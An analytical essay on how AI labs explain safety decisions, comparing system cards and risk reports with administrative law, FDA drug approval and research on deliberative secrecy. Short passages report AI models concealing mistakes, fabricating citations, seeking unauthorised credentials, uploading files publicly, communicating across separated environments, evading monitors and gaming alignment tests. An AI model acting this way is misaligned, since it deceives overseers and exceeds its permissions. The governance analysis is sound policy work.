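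This reasoning is public, so anyone can dispute it. One can reply, for example, that every lab in a race could make the same argument, and that a promise to stop matters most when the lab has a lot to lose by stopping. Outsiders can't easily check how the policy would work in practice, because they would need to know how Anthropic measures its lead and how large a lead counts as significant. The test scores in a system card don't provide that information.

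The new policy also makes Anthropic's decisions somewhat harder to predict. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, describes a shift from pass-or-fail thresholds to an overall assessment of risk. It adds that Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because of a separate judgement about cyber risk, not because of the policy. This was one of the most restrictive release decisions any lab had made, and readers couldn't have predicted it from the policy.

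### Arguing for a conclusion

The main difference between a risk report and a system card is that a risk report argues for a conclusion. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model doesn't pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible", and it excludes cases in which people with harmful intentions play a central part. Readers can therefore tell what the evidence is meant to support and which dangers need a separate argument.

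Small changes of wording in such reports can be important. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic said it had rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low". In the September card for Opus 5.5, it rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low" and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report. The two ratings may not be comparable, since one covers a single model and the other is an overall assessment. But if Anthropic thinks the risk has gone up, it should say so plainly in the system card's summary, because that is among the most important things it could tell the public.

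A safety case is a more structured way to argue for a conclusion. The writer starts with a specific claim, such as that an AI agent won't be able to reach the open internet during a training run. They divide it into smaller claims, perhaps that the network blocks outside connections, that a monitor would notice an attempt, and that someone could stop the run in time. The writer gives evidence for each smaller claim and lists the assumptions that would undermine the case if they were wrong. This makes it easier to spot claims that lack evidence, for example if nobody has tested how quickly staff can stop a run.

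OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply a similar structure to training runs, with full safety cases as the eventual goal. The timing is the most valuable part, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, when a system card would have come too late. But documentation that stays inside the company would help its managers more than anyone else.

Incident reports come later, when earlier claims can be checked. In September, OpenAI also disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Scripps News reported that OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials they weren't authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet, and communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI published a voluntary framework for tracking and reporting such incidents in future.

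The disclosure gave outsiders something concrete to compare with OpenAI's assurances. But the six incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many OpenAI considered and how it chose these. California cites more than 80 losses of control in its lawsuit, but it may well have counted differently. As long as each company defines an incident for itself, a low number could mean that its models are safe or that its definition is narrow.

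### What the scorecards measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies' openness on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. IBM scored highest with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had made the index more demanding, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less.

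The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. In July 2025 Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the highest grade, again a C+.

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the July edition, shows how the grading works by listing what each of seven companies had published about its main model's dangerous capabilities. For biology and chemistry, it lists a high level of detail and more than ten evaluations for Anthropic, a moderate level of detail for Google DeepMind, and "None" for DeepSeek.

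Comparisons like this reveal which companies publish nothing, but they are less useful for judging whether a company made a sound decision. A lab can score well by reporting ten tests in detail without explaining why it released the model. IBM's score of 95 shows that it is open about its models, which are well behind the frontier, but not how it would handle a dangerous one. Those who compile an index also mostly accept published claims without checking them. If OpenAI's health scores were wrong until it corrected them, checking only whether scores existed would not have revealed the error.

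### Would better evidence be enough?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks much of the current debate about having outside experts verify labs' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on that test.

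She thinks labs should publish much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risks, find ways to test them, and share as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra also argues that publishing more detail would help labs learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers rely on one another's papers, system cards and risk reports, which usually aren't detailed enough for anyone to copy a method. She says publication would also bring in scientists who don't stand to gain much from faster AI development, and would let everyone see which investigators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra admits that full openness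 isn't possible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, for instance, it described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

I find this a persuasive account of what safety research needs. When the science is this immature, a capable writer can build a plausible case for "low risk" on quite weak evidence. Astra's system card is valuable largely because OpenAI published results that count against its own conclusion.

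But evidence can't replace reasons, because the same evidence can support different decisions. Suppose two labs each find that their monitors miss 89% of a model's deliberate errors. One delays the launch, while the other goes ahead because the model rarely makes such errors unless told to. They agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the burden of proof, and more test results may never settle the disagreement. A lack of reasons was also part of Mowshowitz's difficulty with the Argon report. He had 217 pages of material but often couldn't tell what Google thought a result meant.

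Some decisions depend little on test results. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because of what competitors would do, and publishing every evaluation of Claude wouldn't have revealed that reason. Cotra mainly wants to help the industry develop shared safety standards, and evidence probably does matter most for that. People who want to know whether a company is using its power properly also need to know how it made its decisions. Full test records for GPT-6.1 Astra would help other labs learn how a model oversteps its authority, but they wouldn't show why OpenAI shelved the model instead of limiting it to approved testers, as it had just done with the original Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

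## How does public law treat setting an agenda and taking a final decision?

Governments also choose which dangers to work on, and then take final decisions about some of them. Under American law, courts review the final decisions much more closely. A federal agency that makes or repeals a rule has to explain why, and a court can overturn the decision if the explanation is poor. An agency seldom has to defend in court its choice to work on one danger rather than another, although it still publishes more about that choice than AI labs do.

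### Reasons for a final decision

The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 requires fairly little of an agency making a rule. The agency must announce the proposal, let people comment, and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The Act also lets courts set aside arbitrary or capricious decisions, and judges have derived most of the modern duty to give reasons from that provision.

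The leading case arose from a 1977 US Department of Transportation order requiring carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The department's road-safety agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to fit about 99% of new cars with automatic belts, most of which owners could permanently detach. The agency decided that the requirement would cost about $1 billion for very little benefit, and repealed it.

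In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags, which it still thought effective. The agency had also dismissed the safety benefits of automatic belts too quickly, based on a finding that didn't fit the evidence. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be expert judgement. Judges may not substitute their own policy views for the agency's, and they will accept a rather unclear explanation if they can follow the agency's reasoning. The Court added that an agency must explain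 more when it reverses a rule than when it never acted.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same question as the airbag case. If OpenAI were an agency, a reviewing court would expect it to explain why it rejected the narrower option of releasing the model only to approved testers.

### The reasons given at the time

An agency must also defend its decision in court on the reasons it gave when it acted. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their reorganisation plans. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors, citing principles from earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the SEC's order, and declined to uphold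 it on other grounds. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order. It repeated that a court must judge an agency's decision solely by the grounds the agency invoked, and that the agency must state them clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess.

Courts are less strict with other public bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it.

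The Supreme Court applied the rule in a major case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017, the department's acting head had ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had entered the United States as children. She relied on advice that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor defended the decision with several additional policy reasons, which the Court disregarded. Everyone agreed that the department was allowed to end the programme. It lost because the original memo supported ending only benefits such as work permits, and gave no reason for ending the protection from deportation.

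An agency that wants to rely on new reasons has to make a new decision through the proper procedure. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes the rule as giving an agency "only one bite at the apple", which is slightly too strict, since the SEC got a second chance by deciding again.

Courts used to require much less of agencies. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a regulation because the government's lawyer could suggest a theoretical justification for it. The lawyer's suggestion is almost exactly what Lazar calls a mere justification. Since *Chenery* and *State Farm*, an agency has needed something closer to his idea of an explanation, namely the reason it gave at the time, supported by evidence.

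The stated reason can still be false, and courts usually accept the reason an agency gives. In 2019 the Supreme Court did find that the Trump administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext, but the plaintiffs had obtained internal records that contradicted it. The *Chenery* rule is therefore better at stopping officials from changing their reasons later than at catching those who misled from the start.

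Even so, a rule like this would help with disputes about labs. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI would have needed to show that it had relied on its narrower reading of its framework when it released the model. A dated internal record would probably have been enough.

The duty to give reasons is less secure than its long history suggests. Pierce, who wants to keep it, admits that it is hard to find in the text of the Act. He quotes Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who wrote as an appeals court judge in 2008 that a related duty to disclose technical studies "cannot be squared with the text". It is also unclear whether the duty to give reasons binds a president who acts directly. But in 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court relied on the duty to explain changes of position.

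Each new president now tries to reverse much of what the last one did, and Pierce thinks the economy and society would suffer badly if policy reversed every four to eight years. If courts demand reasons and evidence, agencies can still make big changes, but only when they can support them. Four justices in *State Farm* were more permissive and thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its programmes.

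Labs can change their safety policies much faster than governments change hands, and for reasons as simple as a rival's launch. Pierce's argument applies fairly well to labs because researchers, customers and legislators make plans that depend on those policies. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a justification for changes to a framework, but it does not assign any court to decide whether the justification is good.

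### Choosing what to work on

Courts look much less closely at how an agency uses its time. In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that the FDA had never approved the drugs for executions, and that untrained staff might use them in ways that caused a slow and painful death. The FDA refused to act. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and said that it generally pursued such cases only if there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud.

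In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. To decide whether to bring a case, an agency has to consider whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the resources. The Court thought agencies far better equipped than judges to set these enforcement priorities. A refusal also doesn't usually coerce anyone, and it gives a court less to examine than an action would. The Court compared such a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect.

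Congress can override this presumption by setting a standard. One labour statute, for example, said the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election if he found probable cause to believe a violation had occurred, and the Supreme Court had allowed review of his refusal to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains that the test is whether a statute is so broad that a court has "no law to apply". The Court also left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to giving up its statutory responsibilities.

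Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but objected to the presumption against review. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring heavily to agencies, and he thought an agency could generally justify a refusal by saying that other problems were more pressing. The Court had suggested that review might be possible if an agency refused to act because it wrongly believed it lacked jurisdiction. Marshall pointed out that nobody can tell why an agency refused unless it gives a reason, and he thought the Administrative Procedure Act might well have required the FDA to state one.

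His approach is useful for thinking about labs because it separates stating a reason for a priority, which takes a paragraph, from proving to a judge that it was the right priority, which could take years.

In 2004 the Supreme Court made it harder still to challenge an agency's general performance. The Bureau of Land Management has to keep certain public land suitable for possible protection as wilderness. Campaigners argued that it had let off-road vehicles damage some of this land in Utah. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, they also argued that it had failed to follow its own land-use plans. The Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* that a plaintiff can force an agency to act only if the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau had a mandatory goal but could choose how to reach it. The Court said the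 main purpose of this limit was to protect agencies' lawful discretion.

The Bureau's plans were much like the targets in Anthropic's safety roadmap. Outsiders could read the plans and complain if the Bureau didn't follow one, but a judge wouldn't order the Bureau to follow it.

The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts matters "relating to agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking procedures, and an agency can issue general statements of policy without inviting comments. A road-safety agency could move its own engineers from work on brakes to work on batteries without asking the public first.

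### Petitions, plans and budgets

Outsiders can make an agency explain why it won't take up a problem. The Administrative Procedure Act gives interested people a right to petition for a new rule, and *Heckler v. Chaney* left open whether a court could review an agency's refusal to make one.

In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority and that regulating then would be unwise even if it had the authority. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that it could review the refusal. It reasoned that agencies refuse petitions for new rules less often than they decline to enforce the law, that these refusals are more likely to depend on legal questions, and that agencies must explain them publicly.

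Courts are very deferential in this kind of review, but the EPA still lost. Its reasons for not regulating included the government's existing voluntary programmes and the president's ability to negotiate with other countries. Under the Clean Air Act, however, the decision depended on whether the gases contributed to air pollution that endangered public health or welfare. The Court held that the EPA could decline to regulate only if it determined that they didn't, or reasonably explained why it couldn't or wouldn't decide. The petitioners had therefore made the agency deal with a danger it preferred to leave alone. Nobody has a comparable right to make an AI lab deal with a danger it has left off its list.

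Federal agencies also publish their plans in the Unified Agenda, which normally appears twice a year and lists the rules they are working on or expect to propose, with a short description, the legal authority and a timetable for each. Agencies don't have to finish everything on the list and may work on things that aren't on it. Like OpenAI's list of tracked risks, the agenda gives readers little information about what its authors considered and rejected.

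Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, goes further for an agency's most important planned rules. It calls for an annual plan that states the agency's priorities and why each rule is needed. If a rule would reduce a risk to health, safety or the environment, the plan should also explain how large that risk is compared with the others the agency is responsible for. Labs publish almost nothing of this kind, although it is some of the most useful information an outsider could have about a safety agenda.

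Budgets probably reveal the most. Each year, when an agency asks Congress for money, it publishes the spending and staffing of its main programs. A reader can see roughly how the FDA divides its resources among food, drugs and medical devices. These figures are too coarse to show why an inspector visited a particular factory, but they would show if a program had quietly lost half its staff.

### Drafts, advice and adopted reasons

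A duty to give reasons doesn't oblige an agency to publish everything its staff wrote before a decision. In the United States, deliberative privilege lets agencies keep advice, drafts and recommendations confidential if they came before the decision. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, exempts documents covered by this privilege. Courts mostly justify the privilege by arguing that officials give franker advice in private, a claim that researchers have tested with mixed results.

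*NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) set out the main distinction. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decides whether to bring cases over unfair labour practices, and his office wrote memos explaining its conclusions. Sears asked to see them. The Supreme Court held that the office had to disclose memos explaining why it wouldn't bring a case, because they ended the matter. The office could withhold memos directing staff to bring one, because the case was still to come and the memos contained legal strategy.

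The Court thought the public had only a marginal interest in arguments an agency had rejected, but a strong interest in the reasons it had adopted. If an agency expressly adopts an internal memo as the explanation for its decision, the memo loses the protection of the privilege. However, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require agencies to write explanations they wouldn't otherwise have written.

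Under *Chaney*, judges usually can't review an agency's decision not to pursue a possible violation, but under *Sears*, anyone may be able to read the memo that explains the decision, if there is one. American law therefore restricts who can overrule an agency's priorities much more than who can learn the reasons for them.

It can be hard to tell which document is final. In 2011 the EPA proposed a rule on industrial cooling systems, which draw in water and can kill fish and other wildlife. In 2013 two wildlife agencies drafted opinions that the proposal was likely to jeopardise protected species. Their senior officials didn't approve the drafts, talks continued, and the EPA changed its proposal. In 2014 the agencies issued a final opinion that the new version was unlikely to jeopardise any species. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the earlier drafts.

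The Supreme Court sided with the agencies in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). It held that a draft doesn't become final just because nothing comes after it, since officials sometimes abandon a proposal. It said courts should ask whether the agency treated the document as its settled view. The two dissenting justices thought these drafts had a large practical effect, because a finding of jeopardy would usually make the EPA change its rule.

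The dissent has a point that matters for labs, because a safety finding can shape a product without ever becoming the lab's final position. If a safety team finds a model too dangerous to release and the lab then retrains it, the first finding could stay private under *Sierra Club*. Readers would see only the more favorable assessment of the retrained model.

Deliberative privilege also has limits. It generally covers opinions and advice but not purely factual material that an agency can separate from them. In 2016 Congress required agencies to foresee actual harm from disclosure before withholding a record, and it ended the privilege for records that were at least 25 years old when requested. The 25-year limit helps historians, but it is longer than any leading AI lab has existed, except for parts of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

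### Europe and England

European Union law imposes a wider duty to give reasons than US law does. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This covers legislation as well as decisions about individuals, so EU lawmakers must give reasons for the laws they pass, which Congress doesn't have to do.

The EU also protects internal deliberation, but less firmly than American law does. Under Regulation 1049/2001, an institution can refuse access to internal documents while a decision is pending if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. After the decision, it can still withhold opinions from its internal deliberations on the same condition. In both cases, it must release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An American agency that relies on the deliberative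 process privilege under the Freedom of Information Act doesn't have to apply this public-interest test.

The European Commission publishes its priorities in an annual work programme. Citizens can ask it to propose a law by collecting a million signatures from across the EU. The Commission doesn't have to propose one, but it does have to explain what it will do, if anything, and why.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges have made exceptions where fairness requires them. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), four men serving mandatory life sentences challenged how the Home Secretary set the minimum time each had to spend in prison. The House of Lords held that a prisoner was entitled to know the substance of the judges' advice about that minimum, and the minister's reasons if he departed from it. The prisoners had a right to make their case to the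 minister, which they could hardly do without knowing what they had to answer.

*Doody* is most useful to people who are the subject of a decision, and much less useful to the public at large, which is the group most affected when a lab releases a model. English courts have also been reluctant to demand reasons for some expert judgements. In 1994 a court held that a funding body didn't have to explain why it had given a dental institute a low research rating, partly because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. A lab could make much the same argument about which safety research it considers promising.

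In a more recent case, which is closer to a release decision, councillors in Dover approved a large housing development in protected countryside despite serious objections from their planning officers. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that they should have given proper reasons. Regulations already required reasons in that case, but the Court said the common law could also require them when councillors approved a controversial scheme against their officers' advice. By analogy, a lab's leadership would owe the fullest explanation when it released a model that its safety committee had wanted to hold back.

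### Approving a drug

Drug approval is probably the closest government equivalent to deciding whether to release a model. In both cases, a company has developed a product that could help many people and seriously harm some, most of the evidence comes from the company's own tests, and somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

When the FDA approves a new kind of drug, a 2007 law requires it to publish much of its reasoning. It must post the main review documents within 30 days of approval and a summary review within 48 hours, unless the summary needs redactions. The summary must cover the conclusions of the different specialists, any critical disagreements within the review team, and how the team resolved them. Senior officials must record whether they agree. The documents also name the staff who took part in the decision, if they consent, and managers may not alter a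 scientist's review once it is final.

This is much more than a strict reading of deliberative privilege would require. Congress decided that, for new drugs, the public should be able to read the internal argument as well as the official conclusion. The FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows why that can matter. The agency's outside advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that the drug worked, and its own statistical reviewers were unconvinced. The FDA approved it anyway because it reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought that reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Doctors and insurers could read the dissent, and many decided against the drug.

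The FDA was far less open about refusals. When it turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems, and for decades it generally kept these letters confidential. Companies could describe the refusal however they liked, within the limits of securities law. In a 2015 article in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with what companies had told the public. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and their press releases matched only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, but only one of the related press releases mentioned this.

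In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for products it had since approved. That September it released 89 more, including some for products it hadn't approved, and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and other confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

Lurie and colleagues' results are a good reason to be wary of a one-line explanation for shelving an AI model. But OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was more like a drug company abandoning a product before applying for approval, and the FDA doesn't publish a letter when that happens. The public may still learn something from the trial results, because American law requires sponsors to register many clinical trials and report what they found, even for products that never reach the market, although compliance has been patchy. A similar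 rule for AI labs would require them to report the test results for a shelved model, but not to describe the meeting where they decided to shelve it.

The biggest difference is that the FDA judges another organisation's product, while a lab decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. The lab's reasons are especially important because there may be no independent reviewer, but they are also less reliable because the lab profits from the launch. Publishing disagreement among its own staff, as the FDA does, would partly make up for this.

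### Does the analogy hold?

Scholars have begun to apply administrative law to AI, though often to different questions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. He thinks experience with agencies is useful because Congress and the courts also oversee bodies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. In his view, requiring agencies to give reasons and consider the whole record helps overseers who can't judge the substance of a decision.

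One of Caputo's examples is close to safety prioritisation. AI companies have limited resources for red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and he suggests that an AI system might be good at deciding where to use those resources. To keep the system in line with the company's goals, he would require explanations for the allocation and a person's approval for very large shifts. He doesn't argue that the company owes the public the same explanations, but a lab that had them on file could publish a summary with fairly little extra work.

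*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) covers the rules that AI models and online platforms follow, such as the constitutions that developers write for their models. It recommends plain-language rulebooks, records of changes, short statements of reasons for major updates, and a way for people to petition for a change and get a response. Much of this resembles the Administrative Procedure Act and would transfer easily to a lab's safety framework. The paper has much less on research priorities or launches.

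Abiri also warns that a company can't authorise itself by copying public procedures. Meta's Oversight Board issues reasoned opinions about what people may post. These can make moderation less arbitrary, but they don't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. He cites survey research from China in which people were more willing to accept policies, including online censorship, as legitimate merely because they took a legal form. A lab could therefore win public acceptance by publishing well-written reasons, without accepting any real limits on what it does.

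The harder question is whether labs can claim the freedom that agencies have over their agendas.

| | Federal agency | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its goals | Congress, by statute | Founders, board and investors |
| Who sees how it divides money and staff | Congress, and anyone who reads the published budget | Mainly its managers and board |
| What it owes people who ask it to tackle a danger | A reasoned answer, if they petition for a rule | Nothing |
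| Who can test its reasons for a final decision | Courts, if somebody with a right to sue does so | The AI Office in the EU; rarely anyone in the United States |

Some arguments in *Chaney* apply to labs. A judge would struggle to rank interpretability research against work on biological weapons, and a lab's choice of research topics rarely coerces anybody. But the Court was willing to leave agencies alone partly because Congress could set priorities itself or limit their discretion. Congress also controls their budgets and can summon their leaders to explain themselves, and voters can replace the president who appoints many of those leaders. A lab without such overseers has a weaker case for being left alone, and public disclosure would have to provide some of the oversight that Congress provides for an agency.

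A lab can argue that it should disclose less than an agency because it is private. It spends its investors' money, has no power to fine or license anyone, and competes with companies that would benefit from knowing its plans. This is a good argument against publishing details of individual experiments or staff, but it is much weaker for dangers that the lab creates. The FDA was deciding how much effort to put into a problem that other people had caused, since it had not made the drugs that Oklahoma and Texas planned to use. A lab that neglects a danger in its own model doesn't have that excuse.

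The comparison with agencies also makes the demand on labs look less radical. *Chaney* and *Norton* limit what courts can do about an agency's priorities, but they don't make those priorities secret. If a lab disclosed only as much as an ordinary federal agency, it would publish its safety spending and staff numbers by program, a list of planned work with dates, and reasoned answers to some outside requests. No major lab currently does all of this. The case for disclosing more than an agency does is strongest when a lab's own models pose serious risks that nobody at the lab is studying.

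The comparison helps labs less with release decisions, because agencies have to explain their final decisions in detail. Judicial review itself would be hard to copy. A court can cancel a car-safety rule and send it back to the agency, but a lab can't recall a model after publishing its weights. If a model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can withdraw it, so outsiders who find a flaw in the published reasons could still change the outcome.

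## Do people decide better when their deliberation is private?

Deliberative privilege rests on the claim that advice is franker in private, and the same claim could justify keeping a lab's safety meetings closed. People long defended it mostly by appeal to common sense, but economists have since modelled it, and an unexpected event at the US central bank let them test it. The evidence partly supports the claim. People seem to ask fewer questions when they expect outsiders to read the record, and may disagree less. But they also prepare better, and the main studies don't show that private meetings lead to better decisions.

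### An adviser with a reputation to protect

In the standard economic model of an employer who can't see how hard an employee works, more information about the employee never hurts the employer. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considered a different problem, where an expert may ignore useful evidence in order to look able. He distinguished between publishing what the expert did and publishing the results. Experts who know that people will see the results have a reason to be right. If people also see what the experts did, the experts may prefer to do whatever an able expert would probably do.

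In an invented example, a lab's new model is 80% likely to be safe, and an adviser studies it and reports "safe" or "unsafe". Half of all advisers are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and read it correctly 55% of the time. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and outsiders expect them to report what they find.

An able adviser says "unsafe" 26% of the time (18% correct warnings and 8% false alarms). A poor adviser says it 47% of the time, and most of those warnings are false alarms. Someone who hears only the warning should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the adviser is able from 50% to 26/73, or about 36%. If the model later proves unsafe, that estimate should rise to about 62%.

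| Chance that the adviser is able, if the report was | Outcome unknown | Model proves safe | Model proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 58% | 62% | 18% |
| "Unsafe" | 36% | 18% | 62% |

Now suppose the adviser's evidence points to danger. There is still about a 60% chance that the model is safe, because most models are safe and the evidence is often wrong. If outsiders see only the report, the adviser's reputation will be 58% after saying "safe" and 36% after an honest warning. If they also learn how the model turned out, the adviser's reputation will average 45% after saying "safe" and 36% after a warning. Publishing outcomes therefore reduces the reward for conforming by more than half but doesn't eliminate it.

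Better advisers would behave differently. Suppose able advisers were right 95% of the time and poor ones 75%. Outsiders who saw only the advice would still put the chance that an adviser was able at 40% after a warning, compared with 54% after reassurance. But if they also saw the outcome, their estimate would average 40% after an honest warning and only 33% after false reassurance.

In the original example, the adviser who says "safe" is probably right, but the lab would still want to know about a 40% chance of danger. Delaying is better if releasing an unsafe model is more than about one and a half times as bad as delaying a safe one. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden argue more generally that when one kind of mistake is worse than another, showing people the consequences can lead to worse decisions. Experts who want to be proved right may choose whatever is most likely to be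 right.

Prat's formal result doesn't cover my invented example, because he assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that the evidence is good enough to change the best guess. In his model, publishing the recommendation does harm when it's much easier to show ability with one answer than with the other.

His example also applies to AI safety. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common. An able adviser always recognises a safe model but can only guess about an unsafe one, and a poor adviser guesses about both. Anyone who calls a safe model "unsafe" must be poor, but correctly calling a model "unsafe" earns no credit, because a poor adviser is just as likely to do it. So if outsiders see both the recommendation and the outcome, every adviser says "safe" and is right half the time. If outsiders learn only whether the adviser was right, advisers follow their evidence and are right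 five times out of eight.

When the two answers are closer to equal as signs of the adviser's ability, Prat finds that publishing the recommendation as well as the outcome does no harm and helps people judge the adviser. So the model supports secrecy only in some conditions.

Publishing a recommendation is most likely to encourage conformity when nobody will know the outcome for years, because only the risk that events will prove them wrong deters advisers from bluffing. Prat concludes that an action shouldn't be revealed before people can observe its consequences. He notes that more than 30 countries with open-government rules allow some secrecy while a decision is pending. In Sweden, which has the oldest such law, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until officials carry it out.

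A promise of secrecy may also be hard to keep. Once the adviser has made a recommendation, the employer always learns something by looking at it, even if it would have been better to promise not to look. A lab also can't guarantee that a court won't obtain its records.

### The transcripts nobody expected

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that typed transcripts still existed in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to future meetings.

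The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had argued against publication. He told a congressional committee that year that members tested new ideas on one another, rejected many of them and often changed their minds. He feared that if members had to worry about their half-formed thoughts becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The discovery created a natural experiment, because members had spoken for years without expecting publication and then had to expect it. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used it to test whether publication discouraged disagreement. Formal votes were a poor measure because they were usually almost unanimous. Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member argued for a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan proposed. Members voiced disagreement with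 him less often after the discovery.

A simple before-and-after comparison is flawed because the economy and the committee's membership also changed during the 1990s, and members may have had less to disagree about.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to deal with this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. A change in the economy affects everyone at the meeting, but publication should affect newcomers more because they have more need to build a reputation. They studied the 19 people who were members at the time of the discovery, over roughly four years on either side of it. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a computer program to sort the language into 40 topics, which they then used to predict whether a member was dissenting.

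They also divided each meeting into two parts. Members first discussed the economy, for which they had usually prepared. They then discussed what to do about interest rates, starting with Greenspan's proposal, and had to react more on the spot.

| Measure | Average change after October 1993 | Extra change for newcomers, compared with members with 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited in the economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
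| Numbers cited in the policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Separate statements in the policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

(All the percentages are relative to the average before the change.)

Newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics when they discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared more. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. Overall, the meetings became more scripted, as Greenspan had feared, but also better informed.

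The evidence is weaker for dissent than for questions. Average predicted dissent didn't clearly change, and the effect among newcomers was small. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's original record of dissent in their own comparison, newcomers again seemed to disagree less, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The effect on predicted dissent also lost significance when they sorted the language into 70 topics instead of 40.

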